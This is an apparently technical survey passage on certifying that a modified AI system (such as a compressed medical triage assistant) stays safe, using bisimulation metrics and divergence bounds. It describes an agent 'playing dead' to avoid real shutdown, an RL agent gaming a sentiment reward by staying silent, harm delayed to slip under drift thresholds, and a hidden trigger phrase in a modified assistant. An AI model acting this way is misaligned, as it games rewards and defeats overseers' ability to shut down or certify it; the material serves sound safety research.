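To make the comparison a matter of degree, researchers usually describe a system as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability T(s′ | s, a) of moving from state s to state s′ under action a, and a reward r(s, a) between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives a reward t steps ahead the weight γᵗ. In certification, r can instead be a harm score, for example 1 if the assistant has told a patient with an emergency to stay at home.

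Calo, Jonsson and colleagues (2024), in *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently*, credit Desharnais and colleagues with defining such distances in 1999, by means of logical formulas. In 2001 van Breugel and Worrell showed that the distance also solves a recursive equation. Ferns and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in 2004, adapted the equation to Markov decision processes:

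d(s, t) = maxₐ [ (1 − γ) · |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ · W(T(s, a), T(t, a)) ]

T(s, a) is the distribution of next states, and W is the Wasserstein distance between two such distributions, using d as the distance between individual states. Two states are close if, under every action, they give similar rewards now and lead to states that are also close. The distance d never exceeds 1 and is 0 exactly when the two states are bisimilar.

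Some works, including *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), leave out the factor 1 − γ. This makes every distance 1/(1 − γ) times as large (ten times at γ = 0.9), so a certifier has to know which convention a published distance follows.

The equation defines d in terms of itself, but it can be solved by iteration. The iteration starts with a distance of 0 for every pair of states, inserts these values on the right-hand side, and uses the results as the next estimate. The first round compares immediate rewards, and each later round adds one more future step to the comparison. With γ = 0.9, the estimated distance between a permanently harmless state and a permanently harmful one is 0.1 after the first round, then 0.19, then 0.271, approaching 1.

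Each round shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size, because d appears on the right-hand side only in the term multiplied by γ. The solution is unique for the same reason. If there were two, the largest gap between them would be at most γ times itself, so it would have to be zero. Ferns and colleagues show that the error after n rounds is at most γⁿ. At γ = 0.9, 66 rounds bring the error below 0.001, and 88 bring it below 0.0001.

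### Why a small distance limits harm

Let V(s) be the worst long-run harm that any choice of actions can bring about from state s, discounted and scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

V(s) = maxₐ [ (1 − γ) · r(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

Then |V(s) − V(t)| ≤ d(s, t). To prove this, compute V by iteration too, starting from 0 everywhere, where the inequality holds. Suppose it holds after some number of rounds, and consider one more. For any action a, the immediate terms for s and t differ by (1 − γ) · |r(s, a) − r(t, a)|. For the later terms, pair the next states of s with those of t so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. Within each pair, the values differ by at most the distance between the two states, by assumption, so their averages differ by at most W. The two differences add up to at most d(s, t) for every action, so the maxima over actions also differ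 by at most d(s, t). The inequality therefore holds after every round, and in the limit it holds for V.

The guarantee covers more than one way of summing up harm. Luckhardt, Beohar and Kupke (2025), in *Expressivity of bisimulation pseudometrics over analytic state spaces*, prove that the distance between two states equals the largest difference between their values under any formula of a certain logic. The formulas combine the expected scores that follow chosen actions, so a small d limits the change in every property these formulas express.

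### The original and the modified system side by side

The equation compares states of a single process, but it applies to two systems if we put the states of both in one process, with no transitions from one system to the other. User inputs take the place of actions, and the drift is the distance between the two starting states. For the triage assistant, a state is the conversation so far, an action is the patient's next message, and the assistant's reply is the random part of the transition.

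The maximum now runs over every message that a patient could send, tested or not. A bound on d would therefore limit the drift under any input distribution, and the carry-over argument would need representative inputs only for the original miss rate p. But sampling can only show that d is at least some value. Even if a million tested messages reveal no difference, a single untested message that sends the modified system into permanent harm can raise d to 1. An upper bound requires an analysis of the systems themselves.

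The inequality for V concerns the worst possible user, and the same proof works for any fixed script of messages sent regardless of the replies. It doesn't cover real patients, who react to what they read. Suppose the modified assistant gives the same advice more curtly, and some patients leave before they mention their chest pain. The modified assistant would then miss more emergencies. But if r counts only missed emergencies, the states after the polite and the curt reply can still be at distance 0, because the assistant would respond equally well to any given next message.

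A certifier can deal with this by building the patients' behaviour into the process, so that no choice of action remains. This removes the maximum over actions, and the distance then limits the change in average harm for those patients. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (Zurek, Chen and Hanna, 2026) describes the maximum as computationally demanding and too pessimistic when only one way of behaving matters. But without the maximum, the distance does not limit the change in average harm for patients who behave differently from the assumed ones.

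### Discounting and delayed harm

In this example, γ is 0.9 and the original system never does harm. The modified version has a 1% chance, at its first step, of moving to a state in which every later reply is harmful. The equation gives x = 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · x for the distance x between a permanently harmless state and a permanently harmful one, so x = 1. The starting states show no immediate difference. Turning one distribution of next states into the other means moving 0.01 of the probability over a distance of 1, so the distance between the two systems is 0.9 · 0.01 = 0.009.

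If the modified version behaves exactly like the original for 100 steps and then produces only harmful replies, each identical step multiplies the distance by 0.9. The distance between the starting states is therefore 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. Permanent harm that is certain to begin after 100 steps thus counts about 340 times less than a 1% risk of it at the start. The same happens in continuous time. *A behavioural pseudometric for continuous-time Markov processes* (Chen, Clerc and Panangaden, 2025) uses the fact that, with a discount factor c, differences after time T contribute at most cᵀ. An agent that starts misbehaving only late in a long task can therefore stay below almost any drift threshold.

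Moving γ closer to 1 gives late harm more weight but brief harm less. The table adds two cases. Its last column uses an undiscounted metric, similar to that of Deng and colleagues, with a maximum of 1.

| How the modified system differs from a harmless original | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.999 | No discount, maximum 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of permanent harm, at the first step only | 0.009 | 0.00999 | 0.01 |
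| 1% chance of permanent harm at every step | 0.083 | 0.909 | 1 |
| Certain permanent harm after 100 steps | 0.00003 | 0.905 | 1 |
| One harmful reply at the first step, then none | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1 |

For missed emergencies, a certifier can avoid the problem in the last row by treating a miss as permanent, so that the process stays in a state with r = 1 after it. A miss within N steps then contributes at least γᴺ to V. If p is the original miss rate and d the distance for the same patients, the modified system's miss rate is at most

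(p + d) / γᴺ

With p and d both at 0.0001 and ten turns per conversation, the ceiling is 5.7 misses in 10,000 at γ = 0.9 and 2.2 at γ = 0.99. If each of the 500 tokens counts as a step, γ = 0.9 gives no useful ceiling, while γ = 0.999 gives 3.3 in 10,000. A higher γ takes more computing time. Reaching an accuracy of 0.0001 takes 88 rounds at γ = 0.9 and about 9,200 at γ = 0.999.

Removing the discount altogether causes other problems. If the distance is capped at 1, a one-in-a-million chance of permanent harm per step gives a distance of 1, just as a 1% chance does, because an endless run will eventually reach the harmful state. If reward differences add up without a cap, the distance can be infinite.

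The equation may also have infinitely many solutions at γ = 1. Zurek and colleagues therefore define the distance as the value of a game. From a pair of states, one player picks an action to expose a difference. The other picks a matching action and a way of pairing the next states. In the stricter version, both actions must be the same. The first player scores the difference in rewards at each step, and the distance is the total when both play optimally. This total is the smallest solution of the equation, and iteration from 0 still converges to it, though the error may not shrink by a fixed factor each round.

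Zurek and colleagues also prove conditions under which the total is finite. One is that the distributions of next states overlap by at least some share α for any two states and any action. The distance is then at most the largest reward difference divided by α, for example 20 when α is 5% and rewards lie between 0 and 1. This works because two runs eventually reach the same state and can then stay together. An original and a modified system have separate states, so their runs never reach the same one, and even a difference of 0.0001 per step that never stops adds up to infinity. In conversations of limited length the total is finite, but the largest possible total grows with the number of steps.

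### Approximate bisimulation in control engineering

Control engineers often want to know whether a simplified model of a vehicle or a heating system can replace the full one. In the 2000s, Antoine Girard and George Pappas developed approximate bisimulation for such questions. They kept the requirement that each move from one matched state has a corresponding move from the other, but allowed the outputs of matched states, such as positions or temperatures, to differ by up to a tolerance ε. Because corresponding moves lead to another matched pair, the outputs stay within ε of each other however long the systems run, without any discounting.

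Suppose a heating controller halves the gap between the room temperature and its target every minute. A modified version with rounded numbers does the same but adds an error of up to 0.05 °C each minute. If the temperatures under the two controllers are at most 0.1 °C apart now, they will be at most 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1 °C apart a minute later. All pairs of temperatures within 0.1 °C of each other therefore form an approximate bisimulation with ε = 0.1. If the original never lets the room exceed 25 °C, and both start from the same temperature, the modified version never lets it exceed 25.1 °C. For more complicated systems, engineers look for a function of the two states that is never smaller than the current difference in outputs and that matched moves can't increase.

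The example depends on old differences shrinking fast enough to make room for new ones. This isn't guaranteed for language models, since a single different token can change the rest of a reply. The basic definition also covers every possible move, however unlikely. A language model gives every token some probability, so the modified system would have to match even replies that the original will almost never write.

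### What is computable

For a process with finitely many states, a computer can find both the exact bisimulation and the metric. According to Ferns and colleagues, the time to find the exact bisimulation grows as |A| · |S|³, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. For the metric, it grows as |A| · |S|⁴ · log |S|, multiplied by the number of rounds. A process with 1,000 states and 10 actions has about 500,000 pairs of states, so each round requires solving 5 million Wasserstein problems.

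There are faster ways to compute the metric. Calo and colleagues show that it is a transport distance between entire runs of two processes, and use this to avoid solving every smaller transport problem in full at each round. Zurek and colleagues found that an algorithm for solving games converged much faster than simple iteration on ten randomly generated processes at γ = 0.99. The optimal value still varies continuously with the distance when the state space is infinite, as Ferns, Panangaden and Precup prove in *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012), but this result alone doesn't give a number for a particular system.

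A language model has far too many states for these methods, because its state is the whole text so far. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10²⁵⁰⁰ different texts of 500 tokens, and the metric needs a distance for every pair. The text also only grows, so the process never returns to an earlier state where a previous calculation could be reused.

A certifier could instead build a small model by sorting all conversations into perhaps 20 states, such as "warning sign mentioned, no advice yet", and all patient messages into 10 types. The certifier would then estimate both assistants' transition probabilities from recorded conversations. A laptop can compute the metric for such a model almost instantly. The result applies to the real assistants only if all texts sorted into the same state lead to each next state with nearly the same probability. This condition is itself a bisimulation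 claim about a vast number of texts, and nobody has checked it.

Suppose the compressed assistant responds correctly to "I have chest pain" but not to "it feels like an elephant is sitting on me". If both messages belong to the same type, the estimated probability is an average that gives the common phrase more weight than the rare one. The maximum is now taken over 10 types of message rather than all messages, so the metric no longer supports claims about untested inputs.

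If every real conversation is within a distance ε of the small-model state that represents it, in both systems, then by the triangle inequality the real drift is at most the distance between the two small models plus 2ε. The certifier can compute the distance between the small models and use recorded conversations to improve the estimates behind it. But ε is again a maximum over all texts and inputs, so the certifier can't measure it by sampling.

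### Attempts with language-model agents

Recent work on agents mostly estimates a distance of this kind from sampled runs. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's state as its entire history of messages, actions and tool results. In place of the reward difference, it uses a classifier that compares two actions and gives 0 if they are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 otherwise. The divergence is the expected discounted sum of these scores over two independent runs from the same state. Calculating this exactly is intractable, so Abichandani and colleagues train a neural network to predict the sum from recorded runs.

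Both runs come from the same agent, so the result measures inconsistency, not drift. It amounts to a noise floor for whole tasks, which can be high. On ToolSandbox, a test of tool use, Qwen-2.5-7B had a divergence of 0.672, which fell to 0.317 after training that rewarded consistency. On τ²-bench, which includes airline customer service, its divergence was 0.873 before the training and 0.875 after. Low divergence doesn't guarantee good behaviour. On one τ²-bench task, the trained model became more consistent mainly by failing more often, and its average progress fell from 37.5% to 12.5%.

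A tester could adapt the method by taking one run from the original system and the other from the modified one. However, the method pairs runs independently instead of choosing the pairing that gives the smallest distance, so even two identical systems have a positive distance if they act at random, and the tester would have to compare the result with the noise floor. The network's prediction would also be an estimate from sampled runs, with no guaranteed upper limit for inputs outside the sample.

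*What Can a Leaderboard Certify?* (2026), a paper on agents that review biomedical literature, uses a recursive distance between two different systems, which is closer to what a certifier needs. Under stated conditions, a distance of zero implies that the systems behave equivalently. The paper also uses such distances to define when one component can replace another. Because the calculation follows the systems' own behaviour instead of taking a maximum over actions, a small value is weaker evidence about unusual situations than a small bisimulation metric would be.

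Two 2026 papers use bisimulation for other purposes, and their proofs don't limit how far a modified model's behaviour may differ from the original's. *BiPACE* (2026) is a training method that groups an agent's states by a distance computed from the model's internal representations. Its theorem limits an error in the training signal. *Semantic Fusion* (2026) proves a bisimulation for groups of agents with a structured shared memory. The proof concerns how updates spread through the memory. It matches each agent's local memory with the relevant part of the shared memory, and allows one to pause while the other changes. Properties proved for the shared memory then also hold for the local copies.

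## When a system close to a safe one is itself safe

The third premise of the carry-over argument is that closeness to a safe system limits harm. When harm is measured as a rate per conversation, this follows from the inequalities for total variation and for the bisimulation metric (the graded state-by-state distance). But requirements for autonomous agents often have a different form, such as "the agent eventually shuts down", and the premise fails for some of these, however close the two systems are.

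### Agents that shut down

*Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) asks whether an agent that is safe in one environment stays safe in a similar one. It focuses on shutdown because an agent that seeks power for almost any purpose has to keep running. The environment is a Markov decision process with shutdown states that the agent can't leave once it enters them. The agent is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A policy is within ε of optimal if, from every state, its expected discounted reward is less than ε below the best achievable.

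The distance between two environments is the largest distance, under the bisimulation metric, from any state in either environment to its nearest counterpart in the other. The theorem assumes an environment in which every policy within ε of optimal shuts down in fewer than N steps on average. In any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of optimal then shuts down in fewer than N + 1 steps, provided that the agent can't "play dead". Formally, the shutdown states must be isolated, meaning that if the environments are less than δ apart, no other state may lie within √δ of a shutdown state.

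The proof first merges bisimilar states. A policy within ε/2 of optimal in the new environment corresponds to one within ε of optimal in the old one, because a small distance changes a policy's value only slightly. Once the states are matched, the probability of moving between any two states differs by at most about √δ. The expected time to shutdown depends continuously on these probabilities, so a small enough δ adds less than one step.

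The permitted change, δ, can be very small. Suppose an agent shuts down with probability 0.001 at each step, which takes 1,000 steps on average. To keep the average below 1,001, the probability must not fall by more than about 0.000001. Since the proof lets probabilities change by up to √δ, δ can be at most about 10⁻¹². For an agent that takes 10 steps on average, the same one-step increase allows a δ of about 0.00008. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the permitted changes may be too small to be of practical use.

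Eventual shutdown is also a weak form of safety, because an agent can resist for a while and still satisfy the definition. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets stronger requirements, including that the agent not try to prevent shutdown requests in specified circumstances.

### Playing dead

Without isolation, the theorem is false. In the counterexample, shutdown is a permanent state with no reward. The new environment is almost the same, but every route to shutdown now leads to a dormant state. One action there earns a reward of δ and has a probability δ of returning the agent to work. Every other action leaves it dormant and earns nothing.

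With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the distance x between dormancy and shutdown satisfies

x ≤ 0.1 · δ + 0.9 · [(1 − δ) · x + δ]

so x is at most δ/(0.1 + 0.9δ), or roughly 10δ. If δ is 0.0001, the two states are at most 0.001 apart. If each step takes a minute, an agent that keeps choosing the escape action stays dormant for about a week on average and then resumes work. A tester who watches it for an hour after "shutdown" would see it resume in only 0.6% of trials. It may go dormant many more times, but it never shuts down. The probability of eventual shutdown has dropped from 1 to 0, and the same happens for every δ above zero.

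An optimal agent takes the escape action because staying dormant earns nothing. A near-optimal agent might stay dormant forever, since it gives up only a tiny reward by doing so. That agent would still count as unsafe, because the new environment has no route to the real shutdown state. The formal definition of failure therefore covers more cases than the practical danger, which comes from agents that resume activity.

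The discount causes this problem, as it does with other delayed harm. With one-minute steps, anything that happens after the first week hardly affects the metric, but the certifier wanted to know whether the agent ever comes back.

### Fixed policies such as language models

The second result of Gunter and colleagues applies to an agent with a fixed policy that need not be nearly optimal, such as a language model whose actions are tokens. Each state combines an embedding (the list of numbers with which the model represents its input) with facts about the world that the model can't see. Safety is the probability that the agent eventually reaches a shutdown state. The environment may change in two ways. The embeddings may move slightly, as when users phrase their questions differently, and the same actions may lead to different states than before.

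The size of the change, m, is

m = ½ · n · b · (total movement of the embeddings) + (total change in transition probabilities)

where n is the number of states and b limits how quickly the model's output probabilities change as an embedding moves. If m is small enough, the probability of shutdown falls by less than

m · k · 1/(1 − λ) · (1 + 1/(1 − λ))

Here k is the number of shutdown states, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix for the states from which the agent can still reach shutdown. λ is roughly the share of unfinished runs that are still unfinished one step later. With one shutdown state, m is multiplied by 110 for runs that last about 10 steps (λ = 0.9) and by 250,500 for runs that last about 500 (λ = 0.998).

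The bound can be far above the actual loss. Suppose an agent continues working with probability 0.998 at each step and otherwise shuts down. The environment then changes so that the probability of continuing falls by 0.000001 and the probability of entering a state with no exit rises by the same amount. This makes m 0.000002, and the formula allows the chance of shutdown to fall by 50 percentage points, but it actually falls by 0.05 percentage points. The theorem also doesn't specify how small m must be for the formula to apply.

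Gunter and colleagues expect the method to become harder to use with more capable models. A model that is better at telling tests from real use will produce embeddings for the two that are further apart, though testers can at least measure that distance.

### A changed agent in an unchanged environment

Both theorems concern a changed environment. The certifier of the triage assistant has the reverse problem, with the same patients and different weights.

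A modified version of a near-optimal agent may not need a separate theorem. The original claim already covers every policy within ε of optimal, including a compressed agent that is still within ε. This might help with a chess program, but not with the triage assistant, because nobody knows a reward function for which the assistant is nearly optimal.

The proof for fixed policies carries over more directly. It combines the policy and the environment into one matrix of probabilities for moving between states, and the later steps use only the size of the change in this matrix. Compressing the weights changes the matrix just as a new environment would. If tᵢ is the total variation distance between the two systems' action distributions in state i, the absolute changes in the matrix's entries add up to at most 2 · Σtᵢ.

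But for a language model this sum runs over every possible text, so even tiny differences add up to a huge number. If we instead weight each state by how often the original visits it, we recover the earlier bound for conversations, which is the sum of the average distances per token. Gunter and colleagues leave to future work a version based on KL divergence for models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning.

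### Closeness to an imitation of a safe policy

When developers fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning, they already commonly limit its drift by penalising its KL divergence from a base model, so that it doesn't pursue reward in strange ways. The base model has learned to predict human text, so it imitates the people whose behaviour the developer trusts. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that a fine-tuned model can stay close to the base model and still do things those people would never do.

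Part of the problem is that KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose doctors never send a patient with crushing chest pain home, but an imitator of the doctors and a fine-tuned model both do so with probability 0.01. Then KL(model‖imitator) is 0 and KL(doctors‖imitator) is about 0.01, but KL(model‖doctors) is infinite. Training an imitator to predict text keeps only KL(doctors‖imitator) small, and that divergence is barely affected by acts the doctors never perform.

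The main theorem concerns situations that the imitator has not seen. It uses an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every program that could explain the trusted behaviour and halves a program's weight for each additional bit of length. For any program that explains the data, there is another that behaves identically until some new event E and then maximises reward. The second program is longer by Δ bits, the number needed to describe E, the reward and the level of reward to aim for. No data can distinguish the two programs before E happens, so until then the second keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first.

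The imitator therefore gives the reward-maximising behaviour a probability of at least 2^(−Δ) once E has occurred. If an agent switches to this behaviour, its KL divergence from the imitator is at most 0.69 · Δ nats over the rest of its existence. If Δ is 30 bits, a total KL limit of 21 nats does not prevent the switch, even if the trusted people would never act that way.

More training data helps very little. It makes some new events familiar, but simple events that have never happened before remain, and the complexity of the simplest one grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

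A limit on total variation would be worse than a limit on KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues prove that the best policy under a total variation limit increases the probability only of actions that maximise reward, even if the reference is the trusted policy itself. If maximising reward is harmful, the agent uses all of its permitted deviation to do harm. A finite KL divergence from the trusted policy at least rules out actions that the trusted policy would never take.

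These results depend on the agent searching for reward within the limit. Compression involves no such search, so a compressed model is less likely to drift in the most harmful way the limit allows. The certifier also has an advantage over Cohen and colleagues' developer, because the triage certificate refers to the original system itself, which testers can run. But a loose limit is dangerous even with the right reference. If the original misses an emergency with probability 0.0001, a version that misses every emergency can have a KL divergence from it of only ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats per conversation.

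### An agent that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument using Mixtral-8x7B, a language model without fine-tuning, as the base model. An agent built on it played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified model played the student. A classifier scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for positive sentiment, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation, including the opening text, ended at 256 tokens. The design capped the agent's total divergence from the base model at 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

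When allowed 20 nats of divergence from the base model, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which gave a reward of 0.5 each. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies and so more reward. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences. After those, the base model predicted more silence, so each further one added almost no divergence. When allowed 10 nats, the agent moved towards the same strategy but couldn't maintain it fully.

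GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and rated the base model's teacher above the 20-nat teacher in 88.7% of cases and above the 10-nat teacher in 84.7%. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversations without raising the limits, silence was about as frequent as before at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. This was despite a rough halving of the divergence per token, so a lower divergence per token did not indicate more normal behaviour.

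Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly says nothing in even 1 of 22,000 real conversations (e¹⁰ is about 22,000). If they are right, the 10-nat agent was more than 10 nats away from real teachers while staying within 10 nats of their imitator. Their estimate is a guess, since nobody can compute the probability that real people would write a given text. The experiment was also small. They did three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which they discarded because the agent had learned too little. They also note that silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so the experiment didn't test the theorem's claim that reward-maximising behaviour is simple. The experiment does show that a model can leave its usual behaviour with only a small, mostly one-off increase in KL.

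### Imitators and agents that ask for help

The remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of explanations that are still plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three plausible models of a doctor give these probabilities for one patient:

| Advice | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Pessimistic imitator |
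|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| GP | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.83, and with the remaining probability of 0.17 the imitator asks a human for help. If the set contains the true model of the doctor, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the doctor does. Any policy within a given KL divergence of the imitator is then within the same divergence of the doctor, so it can't take an action that the doctor would never take. The designer can make it as likely as desired that the set always contains the true model by making the criterion for "plausible" lenient enough.

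A lenient criterion keeps more explanations in the set, so they differ more and the imitator requests help more often. The requests become rarer over time (the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite), but someone must be available to answer them. The policy also can't depart far from human behaviour, which limits how much better than humans it can become. Above all, exact computation is intractable and nobody has a reliable approximation, so Cohen and colleagues could not test the idea. They suggest combining several models as a first step, but hesitate to recommend this where errors could be catastrophic.

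*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) puts the pessimism in the reward model instead, by training it to give cautious scores. In its experiments, policies trained on these scores did better without a KL penalty than with one, while policies trained on ordinary scores needed the penalty. This is evidence about policies exploiting errors in a reward model, not about rare catastrophes.

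*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) instead gives an agent a reason to avoid novelty. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes a very large loss is possible. After a long period of good rewards, it has little to gain from an unfamiliar plan and potentially much to lose. When its predicted value falls below a threshold, it hands control to a trusted mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own optimising never triggers a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has. Unlike a KL limit, this method doesn't require the agent to resemble anyone, and the mentors intervene less and less often. However, the proof is for an idealised Bayesian agent that no computer can run exactly.

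### Which safety properties are continuous

All of these results depend on continuity. A safety property is continuous in a measure if, for any loss of safety the certifier will tolerate, there is a δ > 0 such that drift below δ guarantees the loss is no larger. To set a threshold, the certifier also needs to know the value of δ, and a value as small as 10⁻¹² is of little use.

Only sudden losses of safety matter here. In the fixed-policy case, Gunter and colleagues prove that the probability of shutdown can't drop suddenly but can jump upwards. If an agent is stuck in a state it can never leave, adding a tiny chance of shutdown at each step raises the probability of eventual shutdown from 0 to 1. The jump is weak evidence of real safety, since such an agent might run for years before shutting down.

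| Safety property | Measure of drift | Can an arbitrarily small drift ruin it? |
|---|---|---|
| Average miss rate per conversation | Total variation | No, it rises by at most the drift |
| The same, with outputs drawn at random | Flip rate | Yes |
| Discounted harm | Bisimulation metric | No, it changes by at most the drift |
| Eventual shutdown | Discounted bisimulation metric | Yes, unless shutdown is isolated |
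| Miss rate on the worst single input | Total variation, averaged over inputs | Yes |
| A certain output never occurs | Total variation | Yes |
| A certain output never occurs | KL(Q‖P), modified system first | No, if it is finite for every input |

The worst-input case matters for deliberate attacks. Suppose a modified triage assistant differs from the original only in sending home everyone who uses a particular phrase, and the phrase occurs in one conversation in a million. Its average drift is at most 0.000001, but anyone who knows the phrase can make it fail every time. A small average drift is also not enough for requirements over unlimited use, because even a tiny added risk per conversation eventually makes a failure almost certain.

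An agent's optimal behaviour can also change abruptly. If two plans are worth 1.000 and 0.999, changing one reward by 0.002 can reverse the choice between them, and the second plan may be dangerous. Gunter and colleagues avoid this by requiring every policy within ε of optimal, not only the best one, to be safe in the original environment. A larger edit can remove that protection. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that adding one sufficiently valuable resource that can be reached only through a catastrophic region can lead the optimal policy into that region almost every time. This edit adds only one item, but it may be large under the bisimulation metric because the reward is large.

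In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) explicitly assume continuity across inputs instead of across systems. They study an agent that can consult a mentor, and assume that an action the mentor considers safe for one input is probably safe for similar inputs. This seems reasonable for many medical questions, but it fails when one added word, such as "pregnant", means a drug is no longer safe.

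### Building the measure around the property

In principle, a certifier can avoid these failures by choosing a better measure of drift. If drift is defined as the difference in miss rates, the miss rate is automatically continuous in drift. But to measure that drift, clinicians would have to assess the modified assistant's misses, and the drift bound was supposed to save them that work.

A partial version of the reply is more useful. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suggested penalising divergence at several scales, both token by token and in high-level summaries of the text. A conversation in which the teacher never speaks might look much stranger in summary than its KL per token suggests. The commenter noted that this would need testing. Reducing each triage conversation to its recommended urgency level applies the same idea using one very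 short summary.

Playing dead has a similar fix. Suppose the metric also compares a status label, which is 1 while the agent can still resume and 0 after real shutdown. The label differs by 1 between dormancy and shutdown at every step, so with δ at 0.0001 the distance between them rises from at most 0.001 to nearly 1, and the altered environment no longer counts as close to the original. Gunter and colleagues note that their results also hold for other metrics that limit differences in reward and in next states, as this one does. Because a dormant agent and a stopped one both produce no output, the certifier needs another reliable way to assign the label, such as checking whether any process or scheduled task could restart the agent.

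## Choosing the admissible drift threshold

Continuity guarantees only that some drift is small enough, so the certifier still has to choose a threshold. It can be based on the harm the certifier will tolerate, the original system's random variation, margins used in medicine, or how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. With the figures used below, these methods give the triage assistant thresholds between 0.01% and 0.7% of conversations.

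### Working back from tolerated harm

In this method, the certifier sets the highest acceptable miss rate and then finds the largest drift that keeps the rate within that limit. Suppose the compressed triage assistant may miss 2 emergencies in 10,000 conversations, where the original missed 1. The certifier solves the event bound for each divergence measure to find the largest value allowed. Total variation over a whole conversation can be at most 0.0001. KL(Q‖P) can be at most about 0.00004 nats, which is less than 0.0000001 per token over 500 tokens, and KL(P‖Q) can be at most about 0.00003. Max-divergence can be as high as ln 2, or 0.69, because it limits the factor by which the miss rate can grow.

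Compression causes much more drift than this. The table uses KL(P‖Q), the direction compression studies usually report. The 5.59-bit model comes from *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026), whose method gives more bits to the layers that rounding degrades most. Felicio measured the other models.

| Compressed model | KL(P‖Q) per token, in nats | Multiple of the limit |
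|---|---|---|
| Limit for the triage assistant | 0.00000006 | 1 |
| 8 bits, plain rounding, median | 0.0009 | 15,000 |
| 5.59 bits on average, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.004 | 65,000 |
| 4 bits, plain rounding, median | 0.108 | 1.8 million |
| 4 bits, plain rounding, highest | 0.75 | 12 million |

Helcig and colleagues call a copy "distribution-lossless" if its total variation from the original is at most 0.01 per token on average. That is a strict standard for compression, and their method needs 5 to 6 bits per weight to meet it. The limit for the triage assistant is 0.0000002 per token, 50,000 times lower. Even if the total variation were at most 0.01 at every token, the bound would guarantee identical replies in only 0.7% of conversations.

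A bound on the full text also counts harmless rewording, so this gap doesn't mean that compressed models are thousands of times too dangerous. If the bound covers only the urgency level, a limit of 0.0001 is demanding but not absurd. The version that changed its advice in 30 of 10,000 conversations exceeds that limit by a factor of 30.

The weakness of the method is that somebody still has to choose the tolerated harm, and this may leave less room for drift than it seems. If the certificate allows at most 1 miss in 10,000, and the original assessment established only that bound, then no drift is admissible. To allow a drift of 0.00005, the certifier would have to show that the original's miss rate is at most 0.00005, which takes about 60,000 conversations without a miss instead of 30,000. A developer who plans to compress the model later would therefore benefit from a larger first assessment.

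### Starting from the noise floor

Setting the threshold at the noise floor requires no judgement about harm. Testers accept a modified system if it differs from the original no more than two runs of the original differ from each other. Kang and colleagues use this rule for agents whose underlying model has been replaced. In their tests of three models, reloading the same model changed the share of decisions that complied with the rules by 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points. Two of the three model swaps changed that share by 2.5 and 3.3 points and failed. The third, between GLM and DeepSeek, changed it by 0.7 points and passed.

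That pass is weak evidence of similarity. The 95% interval for the GLM–DeepSeek difference ran from −1.8 to +3.5 points, so the data don't exclude a difference larger than the 3.3 points that counted as drift for another pair. With fewer test runs, the intervals would be wider and even larger differences would pass. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) calculates how often two rules would approve an update that lowers a score by 0.20, when the tolerance is 0.05 and the measurement has a standard error of 0.10. A rule that blocks updates only when testers detect excessive harm would approve it 56% of the time, compared with 0.08% for a rule that requires evidence that the harm is below the tolerance.

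The same problem occurs with single test questions. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) divides the change in a question's score by the standard error of that change, estimated from repeated runs. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 7 of 10 runs before an update and 4 of 10 after it. The drop is 1.4 standard errors, which is within ordinary noise. If the results are 70 and 40 out of 100, the drop is 4.5 standard errors, even though the model's behaviour could be identical in both cases.

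Noise and drift also have different consequences, a deeper problem that more runs don't solve. Two runs of the original may disagree on many patients, but both come from the same distribution P, so they miss the same number of emergencies on average. The certified miss rate already includes this randomness. Drift of the same size, however, can consist entirely of new misses. If the triage assistant changed 0.7% of its decisions from run to run, as Usama and Qadir found for Qwen2.5-7B, a threshold of 0.7% would allow up to 71 misses in 10,000.

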